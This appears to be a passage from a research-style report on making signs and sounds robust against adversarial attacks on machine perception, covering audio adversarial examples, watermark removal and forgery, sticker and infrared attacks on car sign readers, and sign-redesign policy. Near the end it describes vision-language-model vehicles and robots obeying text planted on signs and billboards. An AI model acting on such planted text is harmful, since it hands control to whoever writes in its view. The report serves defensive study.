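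Audio classifiers are known to be vulnerable to adversarial manipulation. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added faint noise to recordings of spoken commands and made a classifier report a command of their choice 87% of the time, without knowing how the classifier worked.

### Wake words and sirens

Companies choose wake words, such as "Alexa", partly so that a machine can pick them out. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) studied what makes smart speakers wake up by accident. Its results suggest that adding a second word helps prevent this in the same way as choosing a word that sounds less like common ones. Keeping wake words distinct from common words resembles keeping a minimum distance between AprilTags, although companies also choose wake words for marketing reasons, as when Apple wanted "Hey Siri" to sound natural.

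Like the designers of OCR-B, these companies were mostly guarding against accidents. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) used a search program to find fake wake words. The best ones woke the device every time for "Alexa", "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri", and 70% of the time for "Hi Bixby". The survey rates "Alexa" the most vulnerable because it is short, but the best fakes for "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri" worked just as often. The fakes also sounded so much like the real words that people might have confused them too.

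Sirens matter more for road safety. *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a siren detector for self-driving cars that uses two cheap microphones. It detected 99.16% of sirens between 10 and 50 metres away. The researchers designed it around existing sirens and report no attacks on it.

Some designers do alter sounds before release, but to make machines fail. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) changes the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that speech recognisers transcribe them wrongly. AntiFake, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes, alters voice recordings to prevent cloning. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that someone who knows how such changes to a recording were made can remove nearly all of them, much as Wang, Chang and colleagues' attacker undid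 the hardening of photos.

### What hardening a siren would take

The object is now a waveform *w*, a list of air pressure values, typically 16,000 per second for speech. A designer could adapt the earlier formulas like this:

choose *w* to minimise the average over *h* of [ max over *a* of *L*( *F*( *h* ∗ *w* + *a* ), *y* ) ]

Here *h* is the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone records after a single sharp click. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which replaces each value in the sound with a copy of that response scaled by the value, then adds the copies. If a click produces (1, 0, 0.5), meaning the click itself and a half-strength echo two steps later, the sound (1, −1) arrives as (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5).

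Attackers already use this acquisition model. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) draws impulse responses at random so that an attack still works after a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone records it. A designer could do the same, because convolution lets the gradient pass back to the waveform. The loudspeaker and microphone mostly act as additional filters, but a small speaker at full volume distorts sound in ways that convolution can't describe. For a siren, the model must also account for movement, because an ambulance approaching at 90 km/h sounds about 8% higher than a parked one, which is more than a semitone.

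How much a designer can change a sound depends on what listeners notice. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in time and pitch, an effect called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to hide attacks that made a recogniser transcribe any sentence they chose, with 100% success. They fed these attacks directly into the recogniser as data. They tested other versions for sound played in a room, but only in simulation. A designer could use masking to hide changes to a spoken prompt. Changes to an alarm can be audible, as long as people still recognise the alarm.

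Masking can limit the attacker too, but only if someone is listening and would react. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) changed a speech recogniser so that attacks on it have to be audible. When they tried an adaptive attack, people could still hear it clearly. Being audible would not hinder an attack in a car with nobody inside.

### Sounds add up

An attacker who edits the recording in transit can change each value directly, and *a* in the formula is that change. An attacker can also play a sound in the street without touching the siren or the car. This adds *g* ∗ *a* instead, where *g* describes the path from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

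Unlike a sticker, which hides whatever is under it, an added sound does not remove the original sound. To cancel the original, an attacker would have to play its exact inverse at the right moment. If the inverse of a 1,000 Hz tone arrives a tenth of a millisecond late, the time sound takes to travel 3.4 cm, about 62% of the tone's amplitude remains. With a delay of a sixth of a millisecond, the amplitude is unchanged, and a slightly longer delay makes the tone louder.

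An attacker who tries to confuse a wake-word classifier has to account for timing. A faint sound designed to disrupt the second syllable of the wake word may do little if it plays during the first. The attacker can't know when somebody will speak, so the sound has to work at many different offsets. A sticker doesn't need to be timed this way because it stays where it was put. *Adversarial Music* (2019) describes music that, when played in a room, stops a device from detecting its wake word.

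Distance can help an attacker more with sounds than with signs. In the open, a loudspeaker 5 metres away needs only a tenth of the amplitude of a siren 50 metres away to be equally loud at the microphone. An attack budget for street sounds would therefore have to depend on where the attacker stands.

The designer can use repetition. Suppose a car classifies one-second windows of sound, starting a new one every tenth of a second, and takes a vote over ten seconds. An attacker's one-second burst touches at most 20 of the 91 windows, so by the arithmetic Levine and Feizi used for stickers, it can't overturn a lead of more than 40 votes. But the attacker can leave the loudspeaker on for the full ten seconds. He can also play a recording of a siren when there is no ambulance, and making sirens easier to recognise would make this attack more effective.

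### How AudioSeal marks speech

Audio watermarks are the closest thing to hardening that researchers have tested for sound. A watermark is a faint signal that software adds to a recording so that other software can identify the recording later. Companies mainly want watermarks to label AI-generated speech. Like hardening, watermarking happens before release and has to withstand later attacks.

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, introduced AudioSeal, which uses two neural networks trained together:

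1. The generator takes a second of speech and produces a faint waveform of the same length, which the program adds to the speech.
2. The program cuts the mark out of random stretches, by restoring the original speech or by substituting silence or another recording.
3. It applies an edit, such as an echo, a filter, noise or a change of speed. It picks an edit more often if the detector currently copes badly with it.
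4. The detector gives every one of the 16,000 values a probability of carrying the mark.
5. Training adjusts both networks to make the detector more accurate and the mark harder to hear.

In the last step, the program splits the speech and the mark into short pieces of time and narrow bands of pitch, and compares their loudness in each piece. If the mark is 25 units quieter than the speech in one piece and only 10 units quieter in another, almost all of the penalty falls on the second, where a listener is more likely to notice the mark. In a listening test, marked speech scored 77 out of 100 and unmarked speech scored 80.

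To check a clip, the software averages the probabilities and reports a mark if the average is above 0.5. A single marked second in a ten-second clip would give an average of only about 0.1, but the individual probabilities would still show where the mark is.

The mark can also carry 16 bits that identify which version of a speech generator made the clip. The software chooses the version whose code differs from the decoded bits in the fewest places, as an AprilTag reader does, but San Roman and colleagues picked their codes at random. With 10,000 random codes, a typical code has two or three others that differ from it by at most one bit, so it isn't surprising that their software identified the right version for only 56.4% of clips.

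Like A5/PC, AudioSeal trains the signal and its reader together, but it trains them on a list of ordinary edits, so its robustness is not certified.

### Removing the mark

San Roman and colleagues tested their detector under 15 conditions, most with stronger edits than those used in training. It was right 96% of the time on average, compared with 85% for an older system, WavMark. They chose the best detection threshold separately for each edit, which somewhat inflates both figures. An attacker with full access to the detector raised its error rate by about 80% while keeping the sound quality high. The researchers conclude that the detector's weights have to stay secret.

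Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) later tested the released models of AudioSeal, WavMark and a third system, Timbre, in *AudioMarkBench*. Attackers who knew the models' weights removed every watermark with changes 20 decibels below the speech, about a tenth of its amplitude. Ordinary edits used in training, such as echoes, had little effect, but some compression methods not used in training erased many watermarks.

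*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) looked at attackers who know nothing about the watermark. The table gives the percentage of watermarked clips detected, at thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips. The first column of figures gives a speech recogniser's error rate on the same processed speech.

| Processing | Characters wrong | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
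|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Pitch shift | 1 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 71 |
| EnCodec | 0 | 68 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 26 |
| FACodec | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| Noise, then noise removal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

EnCodec and FACodec use neural networks to compress sound and rebuild it. AudioSeal, a watermarking system whose architecture is based on EnCodec, survived EnCodec but failed completely on FACodec. Adding noise to the audio and then cleaning it up removed nearly every mark, and the speech recogniser still got about 98% of the characters right. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) explains that a program that cleans up speech treats an inaudible mark as noise.

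Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine audio watermarking systems against 22 kinds of attack, and none withstood them all. After pitch shifts, every system got fewer than 60% of its bits correct, where guessing gives 50%. They also played five marked clips per system through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them. At half a metre, WavMark and Timbre kept most of their bits, but no system was reliable at 5 metres, and a siren has to work at 50 metres.

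When Wen and colleagues trained speech generators on recordings with Timbre's mark, the generators' own speech carried the mark, with about 100% of the bits correct. No other system they tested produced this result.

Newer attacks need even less information. *ScrambleMark* (2026) disrupts the harmonic structure of speech without querying the detector or knowing which system made the mark. It evaded detection on commercial platforms well over 90% of the time, and listeners rated the speech 4.2 out of 5. *SweepMark* (2026) also removes marks without any queries. Wen and colleagues point out that nobody can repair a mark in a recording that is already public. Signs have the same problem once they are installed.

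Detecting a mark also depends heavily on having the matching detector. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector on six kinds of mark and tested it on three others, in unfamiliar languages and accents. In one of the two tests, it identified only 9% of the marked clips, even before any attack.

### Forging a mark

A forged watermark could make a genuine recording look AI-generated. Forging a mark is harder than removing one for an attacker who knows nothing about the system. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Timbre's detector reported a mark if at least 13 of 16 bits matched. An attacker can remove a perfect mark by changing any four bits. An unmarked clip matches about eight bits by chance, so forging a mark means changing about five specific bits to the right values. Random bits pass this test about 1% of the time.

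Ordinary edits almost never produced a false mark, except for very coarse rounding of the sound, which also damaged its quality. Attackers who could query the detector had to spoil the sound to forge a mark, while those who knew the detector's weights could easily forge marks without spoiling it.

Later attacks succeed more often. *Learning to Evade* (2026) reports that defenders caught fewer than 10% of its forged or replaced marks in most tests, and none of its removals. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) cites attacks that replace a genuine mark with a forged one almost every time. If the generator is public, an attacker can run it on a genuine recording.

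### Keeping the mark and keeping the words

Watermark tests measure whether a mark survives, whereas a hardened siren or spoken command needs to be recognised correctly. When noise removal erases a watermark, a speech recogniser still gets the words right. When an attack targets a spoken command, a person still hears "stop" but the recogniser outputs something else, even though the watermark may be undamaged.

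A surviving mark therefore doesn't show that the words are intact. AudioSeal's training even rewards marks that survive editing. *StreamMark* (2026) instead uses a semi-fragile mark, which is meant to survive ordinary processing but break when someone turns the recording into a deepfake. It recovered 99.97% of its message after a cut removed 70% of the audio, and over 99.89% after compression with Opus, a format common in online calls. A digital signature over the exact recording would expose any edit, but Opus compression would also invalidate it.

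Hardened sounds may survive processing better than watermarks have. A watermark has to be placed in details that listeners don't notice, which compression and noise removal discard. A siren's distinguishing features don't need to be hidden, so its designer could put them in its loudest parts, which any processing that keeps the siren recognisable to people would have to preserve.

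## Attacks on real roads and the cost of changing signs

Several researchers have designed hardened road signs, and their assumptions about attackers can be compared with what happens on real roads. Unlike the attacker that Shua and colleagues simulated, a real vandal has to use the same stickers for every passing car.

### Stickers on 14,651 signs

Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to test adversarial patches under more realistic conditions. They took 14,651 signs from street photographs around the world and simulated how a patch would look on each one, using the sign's outline to estimate perspective and its pixels to estimate brightness and contrast. To check the method, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with simulated ones.

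The attacker in these tests knows the object detector but has only one patch for each type of sign, designed from five photographs. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | YOLOF, adversarially trained | DINO, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
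| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

On a stop sign 36 inches across, the smallest patch covers about 9% of the face and the largest pair of patches about 37%. The smallest patch raised the error rates of ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points, and adversarial training removed nearly all of this effect. The largest pair still seriously affected two of the three adversarially trained detectors. Hingun and colleagues argue that such large patches would attract attention, although drivers may mistake them for graffiti.

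Simpler simulations made the attacks look much stronger. In a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs, the smallest patch fooled the ordinary Faster R-CNN on 39% of the signs it had detected without a patch. When the researchers instead pasted a clean drawing of each sign onto street scenes, the rate was 73%. For the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the rates were 5% on the benchmark and 44% with the drawings. Lighting explained more of the gap than perspective did.

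These results mean that a redesigned sign has less room to improve on current ones, at least against small stickers. Nobody seems to have tested a redesigned sign this way, although the software that adds a patch to each photographed sign could presumably replace the sign's whole face first. That would be a much better test than starting from 14 photographs, as Shua and colleagues did.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

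*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, which consistently fooled one car's sign reader in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, computing each on two public detectors because manufacturers keep their software secret. The stickers were meant to stop the car from displaying a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination of car, sign and attack.

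Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both stop-sign attacks tested on the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out a moderately effective attack, since one that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. But 28 combinations with no successes suggest that most of these attacks are weak against commercial cars.

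One reason may be that the cars remember signs. Three of the four remembered a sign after seeing it for just one second. When the researchers hid the sign and waited a minute, the car still treated it as present until it had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers have to work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign only has to work once. Suppose the approach has five stretches, and an attack has the same independent chance of working in each:

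| Chance of working in each stretch | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 100% |

In practice the stretches aren't independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. The same effect makes hardening more valuable than accuracy on single photographs shows. If a redesign raises the chance of reading an attacked sign correctly from 10% to 30% in each stretch, the chance of at least one correct reading rises from 41% to 83%.

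However, the tests covered signs that disappear, while Shua and colleagues and Yang tried to prevent one sign from being mistaken for another. If a car reads "Stop" from 40 metres and "Speed Limit 45" from 10 metres, the result depends on whether the later reading replaces the earlier one. Wang, Xie and colleagues left that question to future work.

False signs have worked much better against commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising to people but like traffic signs to a detector. They drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children crossing sign. Only 21% of 121 volunteers thought the pictures showed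 a real sign.

Together, the two studies suggest that stickers on real signs are a smaller problem than laboratory results implied, at least when the attacker doesn't have the car's software. Objects that cars mistake for signs may be a larger problem, and redesigning real signs does little to prevent those mistakes.

### Infrared light

Many car cameras also detect near-infrared light, which people can't see. A filter would block this light but make the camera worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shone infrared patterns onto road signs with equipment that cost less than $50. Outdoors, with a stationary camera, 80% to 100% of the patterns worked, depending on the attack's goal. In video filmed from a car moving at 30 km/h, the attack worked in 84% to 98% of frames.

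Daylight weakens the attack. In a simulation with German signs, the researchers made a classifier read higher speed limits as the lowest one in 96% of attempts at a brightness of 10 lux, 92% at 2,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Brightness was 25,000 to 30,000 lux in the sunny car park where Wang, Xie and colleagues tested their stickers. The infrared attack therefore seems most useful at night, at dusk or in deep shade. Zimmer and colleagues assumed a camera without an infrared filter and didn't test any manufacturer's own software.

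An infrared attack can also leave no trace on the sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a rotating infrared display that an attacker puts in front of a real sign and switches on remotely to target a single car. With the lights off, both classifiers in the test read the speed limit sign correctly from every distance. A camera inspection could therefore miss the attack, although someone might notice the device.

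Redesigning signs might help a little. Infrared light mainly increases the red values that the camera records, so a designer could include this effect in the simulated attacks and avoid making signs that differ mostly in red. Sign manufacturers could also look for materials that reflect less infrared. The voting on small pieces used with Yang's signs offers no guarantee here because a projected pattern can cover the whole sign. In the tests by Zimmer and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate on German signs from 95% to 63%.

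Their own defence counts the separate shapes in a picture of the sign, because a projected pattern adds many extra ones. On still photographs, it raised an alarm when it counted more than 22 shapes, and it caught about 98% of attacks with no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, was 99%. From a moving car, where distant signs look small and blurred, the best threshold was 9 shapes. About a quarter of attacked images then went undetected, and the F1 score fell to 85%.

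This defence could work poorly with patterned signs. The program could count up to nine shapes in a 3 by 3 grid, plus the symbol, so one of Yang's signs could set off the alarm without an attack. The car maker would have to recalibrate the alarm for the new signs, and infrared patterns might be harder to spot among the coloured cells.

### Missing signs, false signs and written instructions

An attacker can also put a bag over a sign or unscrew it from its pole. No design can help once the sign is out of sight, though Yang's grids could if part of the sign is still visible.

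If a sign is missing, the car needs another source of information, such as a map. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked websites and manuals for 13 car brands with sign recognition. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the system used anything besides the camera. Zimmer and colleagues note that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones.

Redesigning real signs doesn't stop someone from putting up an exact copy. It may even help forgers, because machines will read the new design just as reliably on a fake sign. The signed codes discussed earlier could expose an invented message or a sign in the wrong place, but only if the car checks them.

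The effect of redesign on disguised false signs like those made by Ma and colleagues is less clear. They found that detectors rely mainly on shape and colour, while people rely mainly on the words. Putting more information into colour could widen this gap and make it easier to fool a detector with something that people don't take for a sign. But a more complicated pattern might also be harder to disguise. Testing disguised versions of the redesigned signs would show which effect is stronger.

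Some newer robots and driving systems use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together and can plan actions in words, so they may follow instructions written on an object in view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording, colours and positions that would make such systems obey a sign. In simulation, their attacks worked up to 81.8% of the time on a driving system and up to 72.8% on a drone choosing an emergency landing site. On a small robotic vehicle, the best success rate was at least 87%. In one example, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign saying "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in different colours.

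Ordinary roadside text can cause the same mistake. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving test in which a model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". In another test, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign.

The model reads the billboard correctly but wrongly treats it as authoritative, so making real signs harder to misread doesn't solve the problem. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) stopped every attack on a sorting robot by masking text in images before the model received them. A car can't mask all text because it has to read real signs. A distinctive official design might help a model identify which text to trust, but an attacker could copy it.

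### Who decides what a sign looks like

Road authorities can't freely choose how their signs look. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, has 75 parties, according to the UN's status list. If the Convention prescribes a sign for a rule, its parties must use that sign. They may modify a symbol only if its essential characteristics stay the same, and each class of sign has characteristic shapes and colours.

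The Convention would probably allow a truck with a slightly different outline. It might not allow a magenta bicycle, and it seems very unlikely to allow a background with nine unrelated colours. However, countries may depart from its rules temporarily for experiments on certain sections of road, so a road authority could test hardened signs without changing the treaty.

Permanent changes take longer. The UN's road safety forum adopted a large revision proposed by Lithuania and Luxembourg, according to the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025). Countries then had twelve months to object. Fewer than a third of members rejected the changes, so they counted as accepted on 12 May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026).

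Amendments to the international convention on road signs were proposed in 2024 and are due to take effect on 12 November 2026, except in Chile and the Netherlands, according to a post on the OpenStreetMap forum, *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. The Dutch government rejected them because its approval process takes more than twelve months, according to the United Nations' *Netherlands (Kingdom of the): Notification of Non-Acceptance* (2025). Even with little opposition, this revision therefore takes about two years, not counting the time to manufacture or install signs.

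The United States is not a member of the Vienna Convention. Its signs follow the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, and Canada and Australia have largely based theirs on it, according to AARoads Wiki's *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. A hardened design for use worldwide would need approval under both systems, as well as changes to national rules.

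### Paying for new signs and living with old ones

The United Nations convention gives new members 15 years to replace signs that don't conform to its system, or four years if a sign looks like one in the system but has a different meaning. The UN's earlier *Protocol on Road Signs and Signals* (1953) allowed ten years for most non-conforming signs. A changeover to hardened signs could easily take as long.

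There seems to be no published estimate of what the changeover would cost, but the cost depends heavily on whether authorities wait for old signs to wear out. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million signs, each of which lasts 15 years and costs €200 to replace. It already spends about €13 million a year on replacements. If it switched to a hardened design as signs wore out, the extra cost would be mostly for design, testing and any more expensive materials. Replacing every sign at once would cost €200 million and discard signs that had, on average, half their lives left.

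Gradual replacement would leave about half the old signs in place after seven or eight years. The new signs could still be useful from the start, because each protects its own junction. An authority could begin with stop signs at the junctions where a misreading would do the most harm. But an attacker who doesn't care which junction he attacks could choose an old sign.

Cars would have to recognise both the old and new designs throughout the changeover. This could make the new signs less secure than the published results suggest, because Shua and colleagues tested classifiers that only had to recognise one set of designs. A classifier that also accepts the old signs gives an attacker more ways to succeed, such as putting stickers on a new stop sign to make the classifier mistake it for an old speed limit sign. False signs in the old design would also keep working until cars stopped accepting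 that design.

The Convention lets countries keep an old sign beside its replacement during the 15 years, so that drivers can get used to the new one. This could also help cars that read signs, because they could compare the two, and an attacker would have to change both in the same way to avoid a mismatch. Putting up two signs everywhere would be expensive and add clutter, but it might make sense at a few important junctions.

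### One sign for many changing classifiers

A sign may stay up for 15 years while the software in passing cars changes many times. A road authority can't optimise the sign for classifiers that don't exist yet, so it would have to choose designs that help many different networks. It would then have to publish them with realistic training images so that manufacturers can prepare their software before the signs appear.

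Shua and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because most of the benefit remained when they trained new classifiers on the finished signs. But manufacturers would have to do that training, and not all of them update old cars. Commercial systems also differ greatly. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, the same stickers hid a stop sign from one car every time and never hid it from another. An average improvement across all cars could therefore conceal a new weakness in one popular model.

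Before approving a sign design, an authority could ask manufacturers to test it on their own systems, including older versions still on the road, and to report the worst result as well as the average. Manufacturers could do this without revealing their software, but they would need to repeat the tests after major updates. Someone would also have to decide what to do if an update made an existing sign easier to attack.

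### Warehouses, landing pads and number plates

Hardening is much easier when one organisation controls both the object and the machine that reads it. A warehouse operator can print new floor markers, update every robot overnight and remove the old markers the next morning. The markers don't have to make sense to drivers, so the operator can use AprilTags, which give an exact guarantee against a limited number of changed cells. If the robots don't need to read words, masking text may also be practical. The main remaining danger is that someone with access to the building could copy or move a marker.

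A drone operator has similar freedom with its own landing pads. It can design the pad and train the drone's network together, add a coded marker, and keep strangers away. It loses these options when the drone has to make an emergency landing elsewhere. In the scenario Burbano and colleagues studied, the attacker may own the rooftop where the drone is looking for a place to land and can write anything on it.

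Number plates fall in between. A government decides what they look like and can introduce a new design with newly issued plates, as Germany did with its forgery-resistant lettering. Police forces, toll operators and car parks may use different readers, but every reader handles the same small set of characters in a fixed layout, and the government could require all readers to pass a common test. However, a driver who wants to avoid tolls is in a stronger position than a roadside vandal, because the driver has a clear motive and can spend all evening altering the plate at home.
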